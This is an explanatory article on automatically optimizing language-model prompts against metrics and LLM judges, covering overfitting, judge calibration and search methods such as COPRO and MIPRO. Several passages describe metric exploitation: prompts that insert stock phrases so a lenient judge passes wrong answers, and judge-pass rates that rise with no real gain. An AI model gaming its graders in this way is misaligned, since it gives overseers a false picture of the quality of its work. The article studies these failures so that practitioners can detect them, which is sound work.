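# Optimizing prompts against a task metric: search methods, overfitting and metric exploitation

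## Prompts, metrics and the search loop

Prompt optimization is the automatic search for wording that makes a language model do a given task well. A person supplies a first version of the prompt, some example inputs and a metric, which is a function that gives each output a numerical score. A program called the prompt optimizer then writes new versions, runs each on some of the examples and keeps the version with the highest score. The model's weights do not change, so the method also works on commercial models that users can access only by sending text.

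The wording of a prompt can change a model's score substantially. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM 2-L model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The model scored 34.0% with no instruction, 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." and 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which the paper's optimizer found. Few people would have arrived at that sentence by reasoning about arithmetic, which is why searching is useful. But a search finds whatever raises the score, and the score can rise for reasons that have little to do with the task.

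### A running example: classifying contract clauses

Suppose a legal department wants a model to sort the clauses in its supplier contracts into types such as termination, indemnity and confidentiality, with a one-sentence reason for each label. The prompt has two parts. The instruction describes the task, which is to assign the clause to one of the listed types and give a reason. The demonstrations are worked input-output examples, in this case a few real clauses, each with its correct label and a good reason.

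Contract language is dense, so the department's program makes two model calls. The first restates the clause in plain English, and the second reads the restatement and picks the label. Each call, with its own prompt, is a module. The model that answers both calls is the task model. If the final label is wrong, either module may be at fault, and it is impossible to tell which from the label's score alone. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, call this the credit assignment problem.

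The metric for the label could be exact match, which gives 1 if the output equals the label that a lawyer stored with the clause and 0 otherwise. A reason has no single correct wording, so the department uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge reads the clause, the label and the reason, and returns pass or fail. A rollout is one run of the program on one clause, followed by scoring. Every rollout requires model calls, so an optimization budget is largely a limit on the number of rollouts.

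The department divides its 300 lawyer-labelled clauses equally into training, validation and test sets. The optimizer can read the failures in the training set and copy clauses from it into the prompt as demonstrations. The department uses the validation set to choose among the resulting prompts and doesn't touch the test set until the choice is final. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) also used three sets: it split 100, 200 or 300 examples evenly between finding failures and choosing the prompt, and kept a separate test set for the final score. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, set no validation set aside by default and compared instructions on the training examples. According to the guidance for DSPy, a widely used framework for building programs out of language-model calls, 5 or 10 training inputs may be enough to start, even without labels.

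### The loop

Prompt optimizers differ in their details, but most of them fit a loop that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues wrote down in general form:

1. The optimizer proposes a candidate prompt, meaning one particular choice of instruction and demonstrations for the program's modules.
2. It draws a batch of examples and runs the program on them with that candidate.
3. It scores each output with the metric and takes the average.
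4. It updates its record of what has scored well, which shapes the next proposal.
5. When the budget runs out, it returns the best candidate on the record.

The search starts from a seed prompt, usually written by a person, which is also the baseline for measuring any gain. A proposer model, often larger than the task model, writes the new text. Coordinate ascent, Bayesian search and reflection on execution traces are different ways of carrying out steps 1 and 4. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same cycle as evaluating, pruning and expanding a pool of prompts, and compares it to the older search over neural-network architectures.

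*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of social behavior in household robots, used the optimizer GEPA to tune the prompt of a small task model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. GEPA's proposer model, here OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is called the reflection model because it reads execution traces. For one version of the prompt, the team generated 79 scenes in houses outside the benchmark, 53 for training and 26 for validation. At each step, GPT-6 Astra read three training episodes, with the robot's trace and the verdict on each criterion, and wrote a new prompt. GEPA kept the new prompt only if it scored higher than its parent on the same three episodes, and picked the final prompt by validation score.

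Some of the rewriting was mundane. The original prompt mentioned once that people hear the robot only when it uses its "say" action, and the optimized prompt repeated this as a rule for every answer, refusal and report. Even a clear improvement can break things that used to work. In a comparison on the benchmark's own episodes, one optimized prompt succeeded on 150 episodes that the original had failed, but failed on 54 that the original had completed.

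The practice developed between 2022 and 2024. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) had a language model generate instructions and selected among them automatically. Their Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) matched or beat human annotators on all 24 tasks of one collection. Yang and colleagues followed in 2023 with OPRO, in which the proposer model reads earlier instructions and their scores before it writes the next. DSPy turned the prompts of a whole program into parameters that an optimizer can tune, and in 2024 Opsahl-Ong and colleagues extended the search to the instructions and demonstrations of every module at once. By 2026 large companies use and sell such optimizers. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports tuning a judge prompt with GEPA and about 2,000 human labels to filter web pages about code for a model's training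 data. At Dropbox, Wang and Meyerzon (2026) describe similar work on the judge that rates search results in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Introduces Advanced Prompt Optimization and Migration Tool* (2026) offers the search to customers moving prompts from one model to another, and Google Cloud's *Optimize agent prompts* documents a built-in command that applies GEPA to an agent's instructions. OpenAI, however, is withdrawing its dataset-backed optimizer, according to its *Prompt optimizer* page, and the platform is scheduled to shut down on November 30, 2026.

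DSPy's introductory page puts a typical simple optimization run at about $2 and ten minutes, but its selection guide, *Optimizers*, warns that a single run of the heavier methods can cost hundreds of dollars in model calls.

### The objective and what the user wants

Write $p$ for a candidate prompt, $\Phi_p$ for the program running with it, and $\mu$ for the metric. Each example in a set $D$ consists of an input $x$ and whatever the metric needs for scoring, $x'$, such as the lawyer's label. The optimizer looks for the $p$ that maximizes the mean of the metric over the examples:

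$$\hat{M}_D(p) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,x') \in D} \mu(\Phi_p(x), x')$$

No optimizer can solve this problem exactly. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues point out that any string could fill each slot in the prompt, that the metric scores only the program's final output, and that the search has no access to the model's gradients. Examples and money are usually limited too, so step 2 uses batches, which give a cheap but noisy estimate of the mean.

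The legal department wants good labels and sound reasons on next year's contracts, by the standard of a careful lawyer. Let $Q(p)$ be this expected true quality on future inputs. The objective $\hat{M}_D(p)$ substitutes a few hundred old clauses for future ones and a judge's verdict for the lawyer's. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) notes that an optimizer finds the prompt that maximizes the declared metric, which need not be a good prompt in any wider sense. The protocol concerns the screening of research papers for reviews, where missing a relevant paper does more harm than passing on an irrelevant one. Its metric therefore gives full credit for a correct decision, part credit for a false alarm and none for a miss. An optimizer that maximized plain accuracy would treat the two errors alike.

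### Two ways for a high score to mislead

The two replacements can fail separately. Let $M(p)$ be the average score that the metric would give over all future inputs. The distance between the score that the optimizer reports and the quality that the user gets then splits into two parts:

$$\hat{M}_D(p) - Q(p) = \left[\hat{M}_D(p) - M(p)\right] + \left[M(p) - Q(p)\right]$$

The left bracket is the generalization gap. Practitioners estimate it by subtracting the score on unseen examples from the score on the examples used for selection. It grows through overfitting, when a prompt's score rises more on the examples used in the search than on new ones under the same metric. The right bracket is the metric's score minus true quality, a difference that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calls the signed proxy gap. It grows through metric exploitation, when a prompt scores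 higher because of an error or omission in the metric, without doing the intended task better.

Some invented numbers for the contract example make the difference visible. Each figure is a pass rate in percent, on 100 clauses.

| Prompt | Judge, validation clauses | Judge, test clauses | Lawyer, test clauses | Generalization gap | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 70 | 70 | 68 | 0 | 2 |
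| Prompt A | 90 | 74 | 72 | 16 | 2 |
| Prompt B | 90 | 89 | 69 | 1 | 20 |

Prompt A contains a rule that any clause with a 30-day deadline concerns termination. The rule happened to hold for most clauses used in the search but holds much less often elsewhere. Prompt B tells the model to begin every reason with "Under the operative language of this clause", a phrase that makes the judge more likely to pass a wrong label. The two prompts get the same score on the validation set.

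Prompt A's score falls from 90 to 74 on the test set, which reveals its overfitting. Prompt B still scores 89, because the same judge reads the new clauses and B's stock phrase works on them just as it did on the old ones. A department that saw only the judge's test scores would choose B by 15 points, although the lawyer puts A ahead by 3. A larger test set would not help, because it would only estimate $M(p)$ more precisely, and $M(p)$ is the wrong quantity. A different grader would help. Wahi makes the general point that independent inputs and independent evaluators address different problems. If the lawyer regraded only the validation clauses, the new grades would reveal B's trick but not A's overfitting.

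The lawyer's column is also an approximation, because nobody observes true quality directly. Wahi recommends that a study state what its independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as an oracle.

A gap does not always lead to the wrong choice of prompt. Yang and colleagues found that training accuracy was often 5% to 20% higher than test accuracy, but argued that this does limited harm if all candidates overfit to a similar extent, because their ranking stays the same. In two experiments where they did set aside validation examples, training and validation accuracy rose and fell together. Wahi makes a similar argument about the metric, noting that a judge that adds the same constant to every output's score is miscalibrated but still ranks the outputs correctly. Gaps do harm when they differ between candidates, so it is worth subtracting the seed prompt's proxy gap from the new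 prompt's. In the table, this leaves 18 points for B and none for A.

Both kinds of gap occur in real runs. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a study of one optimizer on five benchmarks, gains on held-out test examples averaged about 61% of the gains on validation examples, though this figure rests on a single random seed and small test sets. Wahi cites an example of metric exploitation in a production system that looks for defects. After a prompt change introduced vocabulary that the judge rewarded, the share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. A judge's reliance on particular wording can also penalize honest work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that failed an agent because its explanation lacked a canonical phrase.

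More searching can make this worse, even when nothing in the system is intended to cheat. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) explains that the more candidates a search ranks, the more likely it is that the evaluator has overrated the winner. The paper calls this problem the "overfitting tax". The name can be confusing because, unlike ordinary overfitting, the problem would not show up on fresh examples scored by the same evaluator.

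Omissions from the metric are harder to classify than errors in it. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) ran three optimizers on questions that require combining several facts, with prompts that also stated requirements the metric ignored. All three optimizers led the task model to write out its reasoning before answering, which violated a format instruction still in the prompt. Under a tight limit on output length, the reasoning left no room for the answer in 14% to 47% of responses. With a looser limit, the same prompts were more accurate, and net losses on the requirements about content stayed below one point. A metric that extracts answers leniently would measure this improvement but miss the format violation.

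## Writing the metric and checking its judge

According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, a medium-sized GEPA run on a program with two modules and 100 examples calls the metric about 1,740 times. Nobody reads that many verdicts, so the metric's mistakes affect the prompt without anyone noticing. How they affect it depends on what the optimizer uses the metric for.

### What the optimizer does with a score

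Many optimizers build demonstrations by running the program on training inputs and keeping the successful runs. In the version Opsahl-Ong and colleagues describe, a run succeeds if $\mu(\Phi(x), x') \geq \lambda$ for some threshold $\lambda$, and the inputs and outputs of every module in that run become candidate demonstrations. In the contract program, if the first module garbled the clause in its plain-English restatement but the second happened to output the correct label, the garbled restatement would still become a candidate demonstration.

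According to DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, a strict metric yields a few good demonstrations and a loose one yields many worse ones. If the user sets no threshold, DSPy converts the score to true or false, so an output that scored 0.1 out of 1 can end up in the prompt as a demonstration. A judge whose verdicts vary from run to run causes a similar problem, because the choice of demonstrations then depends partly on chance.

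*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) tested how mislabelled examples affect a classification prompt by relabelling part of the pool the examples came from. With 30% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell by 3.9 points when the wrong labels were random and by 7.0 when they were plausible, meaning drawn from the three most similar classes. With 30% plausible errors, the examples no longer gave a clear advantage over a prompt without any. With 10%, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, and the examples were still well worth including. A judge's mistakes are probably closer to the plausible kind, since an absurd label is easier to catch.

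The optimizer also ranks candidates by their mean score, and judge errors distort this ranking when they favor some candidates over others. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) took 20 instructions of varying accuracy for each of several tasks and had an LLM judge compare their outputs in pairs. With an oracle that always picked the more accurate instruction, the search found the best of the 20 by the fourth round. With the LLM judge, its choice reached second place on one task but stayed between sixth and eighth on a task about geometric shapes, and further rounds did not help. Replacing the judge with a stronger model, Claude 4.5, led to better prompts on that task.

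Random errors do less harm. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) flipped 20%, 40% and 60% of the external verdicts its optimizer received, and performance declined at 60%, when most verdicts were wrong. The damage was limited because the optimizer also generated its own feedback on each turn of a conversation, without seeing the flipped verdicts. An optimizer with only the verdicts would probably tolerate fewer errors.

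In reflective methods, the metric also supplies text. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extends the metric to a feedback function that returns a score and an explanation. For a fact-checking task, the explanation lists which needed documents the program has found and which are missing. For a task that involves private data, it splits the total score into response quality and leakage of personal information. DSPy inserts this text word for word into the reflection model's prompt, so an error in the explanation can lead to a wrong rule in the revised prompt. If the metric returns only a number, the reflection model receives a generic caption containing the score and has to infer the fault from the trace.

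By default, GEPA leaves examples with a perfect score out of the batch it sends to the reflection model. If a lenient judge gives a perfect score to a bad answer, the reflection model never receives that example.

### Five kinds of metric

**Exact match** suits tasks with one short correct answer. The simplest version in DSPy's *Metrics* lowercases both strings and compares them, so "Termination." scores 0 against the label "termination" because of the full stop. The built-in version in DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation* first strips punctuation, articles and extra spaces, so the same output scores 1, though "Termination clause" still scores 0. Normalization can remove something the task requires. One of the test tasks that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built requires lower case for people's names and capitals for some other answers, so they had to check these rules separately.

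**Token overlap** suits quotations, where small differences should not matter. Suppose that the legal department also wants the program to quote the words that justify each label. If $A$ is the set of words in the program's quotation and $B$ the set in the lawyer's, their Jaccard overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a production system for reviewing contracts in which a quotation passed if $J$ was at least 0.50. Take this invented reference quotation, which has 26 different words (counting the numeral):

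> Subject to Section 9, either party may terminate this agreement on thirty days' written notice. This does not limit any other rights or remedies available at law.

A program that quotes only "either party may terminate this agreement on thirty days' written notice" has picked out the operative words. All 11 appear in the reference, so the intersection has 11 words and the union 26. The overlap is $11/26 \approx 0.42$, and the quotation fails. A program that quotes everything through "either party may" shares 18 words with the reference. It scores $18/26 \approx 0.69$ and passes, although it leaves out the termination. Wahi's system had the first problem. Reviewers accepted quotations that skipped boilerplate or shortened a long provision with an ellipsis, but the metric rejected them.

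Whether a quotation passes depends on the formula as well as the threshold. Token F1, which DSPy offers for inexact matches, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of quoted words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference words that are quoted). The short quotation has a precision of 1 and a recall of 11/26, for an F1 of about 0.59, so it would pass at the same threshold of 0.50.

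**Retrieval recall** is the share of the needed documents that the program finds. If a question about leaving a contract early depends on three clauses and the program returns two of them along with 20 irrelevant ones, it scores 2/3. The irrelevant clauses don't lower the score, so an optimizer can raise recall by making the program return more text, unless the metric limits the number of documents. In their fact-checking task, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues set the limit at 21.

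An LLM judge can also give a rating instead of a pass or fail. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives a code review example in which a judge and a human expert rated software from 1 to 5. One backend service allocated memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the process. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while the expert gave it 1.

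**A composite metric** combines several checks, and a correctness gate prevents the other checks from making up for a wrong answer. One DSPy example is a program that answers questions in tweets. An LLM judge decides whether each tweet contains the right answer and whether it is engaging. A tweet scores 0 if it is wrong or longer than 280 characters, 0.5 if it is correct but dull, and 1 if it is correct and engaging. Without the gate, averaging the checks would give an engaging wrong answer the same 0.5 as a dull right one. When the optimizer is choosing demonstrations, the metric accepts only tweets that pass every check.

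### Lenient and rigid judges

The memory leak is an example of leniency, where tidy presentation outweighs a serious defect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes another code library that contained hard-coded production passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and called the error handling defensive. The judge had evidently processed the relevant code, so an instruction to read more carefully would not have helped.

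Judges can also be too rigid. The judge mentioned earlier failed an agent over a missing phrase. The agent had objected to a revenue target in a services agreement because the contractor did not control the outcome. The human reviewer had objected because such a target belonged in another type of contract, but the agent's reason was equally sensible. In another case from the same paper, the judge failed the agent for overlooking a stray semicolon, even though the agent's main finding was an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal.

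If the judge is too lenient, the optimizer leaves defects in place because they aren't marked as failures. A judge that is too rigid encourages the optimizer to write prompts that make the program use stock phrases.

### How the metric changes the winner

In *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025) used the same optimizer with two metrics on the task of spotting faulty data-analysis code. The optimizer chose demonstrations either by recall, here the share of faulty snippets caught, or by exact match with the correct verdict.

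| Task model | Demonstrations chosen by | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None (baseline) | 100% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Recall | 96.0% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Exact match | 94.6% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | None (baseline) | 70.6% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | Recall | 85.6% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | Exact match | 76.0% | 79.1% |

Exact match was clearly the better target for GPT-4o-mini, and it also gave an accuracy of 82.0% against 70.0%. The baseline already caught every faulty snippet but raised false alarms, which recall doesn't measure. The Llama model missed nearly 30% of the faulty snippets, and recall was the better target for it. Scoring the seed prompt on several metrics before choosing one is therefore worthwhile, because a metric on which the seed is already near the maximum gives the optimizer little to learn from.

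The choice of judge matters too. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) ran one optimizer on legal questions with a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and a strict one, DeepSeek-V3. The judge's disposition affected the winning prompts, and those tuned with the lenient judge held up better when the other judge graded them, so the paper recommends optimizing with lenient judges. But agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than a lawyer's approval, and with GEPA the reflection model would also miss failures that a lenient judge passed.

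*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) used two judges from different companies to score 2,070 runs of AI agents. The choice of judge affected the absolute scores more than the ranking of the agent configurations. This is reassuring, but the configurations were already finished, and a search that tunes prompts against one of the judges may make the two judges' rankings diverge.

### Six rounds of judge calibration

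The obvious way to fix a bad judge is to improve its rubric, the written criteria in its prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (September 2026) reports six attempts to bring a code-quality judge closer to reference scores on 54 code directories. Exact agreement is the share of directories where the judge's score equals the reference score, and mean error is the average distance between the two scores on the five-point scale.

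| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Directories | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline rubric | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasoning before the score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

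Four rounds of edits to the judge's instructions achieved nothing. The sixth round left the rubric alone but had the judge write its reasoning before the score. Wahi's explanation is that a language model writes from left to right, so if the score comes first, the reasoning can only justify a score the model has already given.

The gain is only five directories over round 5 and three over the baseline. Each figure comes from a single run, although repeating an unchanged test usually changed the result by no more than one case. The reference scores are a bigger problem because senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. A model scored the other 39 after Wahi had tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. Every model in the study belonged to one family, so some of the improvement may be agreement between related models.

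The calibration also overfitted. A judge prompt tuned on 15 directories reached 80% exact agreement on those but 51.9% on all 54, which means it matched 12 of the 15 and 16 of the other 39. If the 15 were the ones the engineers had scored, a model labelled the other 39, and part of the drop could reflect the change of labeller.

Other studies disagree about the order of reasoning and score. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found closer agreement with human annotators when its judge gave the score first, which also cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the reasoning altogether and measured how consistent a judge's verdicts were with one another, not how well they agreed with people. Consistency generally fell on easier items. On harder items, it often fell sharply for weaker judges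 but held steady or improved slightly for a few of the best. Trying both orders on a labelled sample takes little effort and is safer than assuming that Wahi's result will carry over.

Rewriting the rubric can sometimes help. *SPLICE* (2026) used automatic search to rewrite a judge's rubric and measured the rank correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings on five criteria. All three of its iterative search strategies beat the hand-written rubric, and the best run reached a correlation of 0.736. Sampling several rewrites at once and keeping the best did worse than the original. The two studies used different measures, since the other one counted exact agreement. If a judge's scores are all one point too high, the rank correlation is unaffected, but exact agreement counts every score as wrong. Rank correlation is arguably more relevant for an optimizer that only needs to rank candidates.

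### Checks before the search

The first check is to have people grade a sample of outputs and compare their verdicts with the judge's. Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If a lawyer passes 90% of the outputs, a judge that passes everything agrees with the lawyer 90% of the time and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes an output. For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.9, so kappa is 0.

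Having two people grade the sample helps, because their agreement with each other shows how well defined the question is. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) made this comparison for judges of AI-written explanations. Kappa between judges and humans was 0.75 and 0.86 on two criteria, which the paper kept as main metrics. The human graders agreed less with each other on a third criterion, the soundness of a plan for testing the explanation, and the paper treated that criterion only as a diagnostic. Running the judge twice does not replace comparison with human graders. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with a human panel's.

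A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate of how often the judge agrees with the lawyer. If they agree on 40 of the 50, a 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 67% to 89%.

The sample should also include different answers to the same input. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studied a judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall. When the judge picked the best of several responses to one request, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have. Much of the overall correlation came from identifying which requests tended to get good responses, which doesn't help in choosing between two responses to the same request. The department could run two prompts on the same 50 clauses and ask the lawyer which output is better in each pair.

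Parsing failures need a separate count. When a metric crashes or returns nothing, DSPy records a score of 0 by default and continues, so a formatting fault looks the same as a wrong answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a new prompt specified a list instead of a single object, and the scoring script crashed on answers whose content was correct. A generous default is worse. In the same project, unreadable output received a fallback rating of 3, which allowed a prompt with no rubric to win. Testing the metric on an empty answer, a truncated answer and a correct answer in the wrong format will expose most such faults before the search starts.

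Finally, someone should reread the labels, starting with the examples where the seed prompt and the label disagree. An import script in Wahi's project marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain string was missing from the record, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. The program correctly reported that one agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the metric counted this as a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Reading the reviewer's comment beside the label would have revealed the error in about a minute.

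## Coordinate ascent and Bayesian search over prompts

The optimizer must choose which candidate to try next. In a program with one module, it can try new instructions and keep whichever scores best. The contract program has two modules but only one score, so it is unclear how much each module contributed to the result (the credit assignment problem). Coordinate ascent deals with this by changing one module at a time. Bayesian search changes several at once and uses past trials to estimate which combinations are promising. Neither method considers why an output failed. According to DSPy's selection guide, its optimizers of both kinds receive only a number from the metric.

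### Coordinate ascent

In numerical optimization, coordinate ascent climbs a function by moving along one axis at a time. For prompts, each module's instruction is an axis. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built a method of this kind, CA-OPRO, on top of OPRO:

1. Pick one module and hold the prompts of all the others fixed.
2. Give the proposer model this module's earlier instructions, each with the score the program got, and ask for $N$ new ones.
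3. Run the whole program with each new instruction and keep the best one found so far.
4. Move on to the next module and do the same.
5. After the last module, return to the first, for $D$ rounds in all.

If the program has $m$ modules and each score takes $B$ examples, the number of rollouts is roughly

$$R \approx D \times m \times N \times B$$

With two modules, ten proposals, three rounds and 50 examples, the search takes $3 \times 2 \times 10 \times 50 = 3{,}000$ rollouts. The contract program makes two model calls per rollout, so the task model answers 6,000 calls. The proposer model writes only about 60 instructions, so even an expensive proposer adds little to the total cost.

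DSPy's version is COPRO, which by default makes ten proposals per module in each of three rounds. The selection guide estimates its cost with the same product. The source code implies a higher figure for programs with more than one module. Once the labelling instruction has changed, an old score for a restating instruction no longer describes the current program, so COPRO scores all the earlier instructions again in every round. Each module then has 10 instructions to score in the first round, 20 in the second and 30 in the third. The total is

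$$m \times N \times B \times \frac{D(D+1)}{2} = 2 \times 10 \times 50 \times 6 = 6{,}000$$

rollouts, twice the simple estimate. The ratio between the two figures is $(D+1)/2$, so doubling the number of rounds costs considerably more than twice as much.

COPRO selects prompts by their scores on the training set. Its compile method takes no validation set, and the code passes the training examples to the evaluator under the name "devset", which could mislead someone reading quickly. The best score in COPRO's log is therefore a training score. If the legal department used COPRO, it would have to evaluate the resulting prompt on its validation clauses separately.

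### How it gets stuck

Suppose the department has a new instruction for each module. The new restating instruction asks for a list of parties, duties and deadlines instead of a paragraph, and the new labelling instruction explains how to read the clause type off such a list. These are invented pass rates for the four combinations:

| | Old labelling instruction | New labelling instruction |
|---|---|---|
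| **Old restating instruction** | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| **New restating instruction** | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Coordinate ascent starts at 0.60. It tries the new restating instruction alone, scores 0.55 because the old labelling instruction expects a paragraph, and rejects it. It then tries the new labelling instruction alone, scores 0.55 again because there is no list to read, and rejects that too. More rounds don't help because each repeats the same two comparisons. The search can reach 0.75 only if the proposer model happens to write an instruction that raises the score by itself and also allows the other change to raise it further.

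This can easily happen in practice. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ADOPT*, point out that an early module usually gets no information about which parts of its output the later modules need. Prompts that look good in isolation can therefore work poorly together. Their optimizer, ADOPT, measures a module's contribution with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages the effect of adding a change over all the orders in which the changes could arrive. In the table, the new restating instruction loses 0.05 if it comes first and gains 0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is

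$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.55 - 0.60) + (0.75 - 0.55)\right] = 0.075$$

The labelling instruction gets the same value, and the two values add up to the full gain of 0.15. Coordinate ascent changes one instruction at a time, so it measures only the loss of 0.05 and discards both changes. ADOPT estimates these values from combinations it has already scored, then generates more candidates for the modules that contribute most.

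Opsahl-Ong and colleagues noted the same weakness, that a change to one module may have no effect until another module improves. They dropped CA-OPRO, which greedily searches one module at a time, after initial experiments because it was no more effective than their other approaches and took considerably longer. They reported no scores for it, so their benchmark does not show how far behind it was or whether a larger budget would have changed the result.

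They kept a simpler variant, Module-Level OPRO, which writes a new instruction for every module at once, runs the program, and records the program's score against each new instruction. This needs one evaluation where CA-OPRO needs one for each proposal for each module, but a good instruction for the restating module gets a bad score whenever it is tried with a bad instruction for the labelling module. Another version gave the proposer model the whole program's history and relied on it to infer which module was responsible for the score. This version was more complex and brought no additional gain.

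### Where coordinate ascent can fit noise

A pass rate of 0.60 measured on 50 clauses has a standard error of about 0.07. The 5-point losses in the table are smaller than that, so the choice of clauses could make a loss look like a gain. Here that mistake would help, because accepting one harmful change would let the search reach 0.75. Usually such a mistake would leave the program with a worse instruction.

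COPRO scores every candidate on the same training examples. This makes comparisons fairer, since an easy set of clauses raises all the scores. But an instruction that happens to suit those 50 clauses will suit them in every round, so repeated scoring will not reveal the overfitting.

The way COPRO stores scores also adds a small bias. When it scores an instruction again, it replaces the stored score only if the new one is higher. With several modules, an instruction from the first round gets three chances at a lucky score, compared with one chance for an instruction from the last round. COPRO finally returns the program with the highest stored score.

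Lucky scores also affect what the proposer model writes next. From the second round on, its prompt lists up to ten of the best instructions so far, from lowest to highest score. If the top instruction ranks first by chance, the next ten proposals will probably imitate it. But COPRO's proposer never reads the training examples or the program's outputs, so it can't copy details from them into an instruction, and COPRO's overfitting comes almost entirely from selection.

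Later rounds are the most likely to accept a candidate that scored well by chance. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied loops in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 held-out examples. The first rewrite of a one-sentence seed instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the current instruction, and using a stronger model to propose rewrites changed these figures little. When most candidates are worse than the current instruction, an apparent gain of a point or two is probably due to chance.

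### MIPRO: propose first, combine later

MIPRO, the main method in the paper by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, first builds a pool of candidate instructions and demonstrations for every module, then searches for the best combination. DSPy's current implementation is MIPROv2.

The demonstrations come from bootstrapping, described earlier, in which the optimizer keeps runs that pass the metric. Its main advantage is that nobody has to write examples for the intermediate modules. The lawyer has labelled each clause but has never restated one in plain English, and the successful runs supply these restatements. A stronger model can do the runs when the task model rarely succeeds, and the paper used GPT-4o for this on its two hardest tasks. MIPROv2 repeats the process to get several sets for each module. By default, each set has up to four bootstrapped demonstrations and up to four labelled examples.

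When writing instructions, the proposer model gets more context than in COPRO. DSPy gives it a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code, some of the bootstrapped demonstrations and a randomly chosen tip, such as "be creative". Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call this grounding. They produced the data summary by having a model read batches of training examples and add observations, stopping after it had five times found nothing new to add.

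Grounding raised Module-Level OPRO's test score from 36.0 to 39.0 on a question-answering task and from 25.7 to 32.5 on a fact-checking task, but lowered it from 76.1 to 73.5 on a set of logic puzzles. It can also put details of particular examples into the instructions. In one run on the question-answering task, the proposer wrote an instruction telling the model to identify a Finnish former boxer who shared a nickname with a Ugandan politician, evidently one of the questions it had been given. With that instruction and a similar one for the other module, the program scored 34.6, slightly below the seed prompt's 35.4, and the search selected plainer instructions.

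The search does not always remove overfitted instructions. In a documented run on a variant of the task with formatting rules, the best instruction began with a question about the GDP of the birthplace of the first female Nobel laureate in physics. It told the model to answer that question in lower case and everything else in capitals. It dropped the seed prompt's separate rules for people, places and dates, yet scored 26.6 on the training examples against the seed's 13.8, perhaps because many answers belonged in capitals and the model now capitalized them more reliably. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues suggest two other reasons why overfitted instructions survive. The search may not have isolated each instruction's effect, or the stray details may act as demonstrations.

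Some of the tips also show up in the instructions. One tip is to use a high-stakes scenario, and the winning instruction on a flower classification task described a rare iris on the brink of extinction, with no information about how to tell irises apart. It scored 45.3% on the training set (34 of 75 flowers), compared with 34.7% (26 of 75) for the seed.

### The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator

The contract program now has four parts to optimize: an instruction and a demonstration set for each of its two modules. With ten options for each part, there are 10,000 combinations, and scoring them all on 100 clauses would take a million rollouts. MIPRO uses a statistical model to choose a small number of combinations to try.

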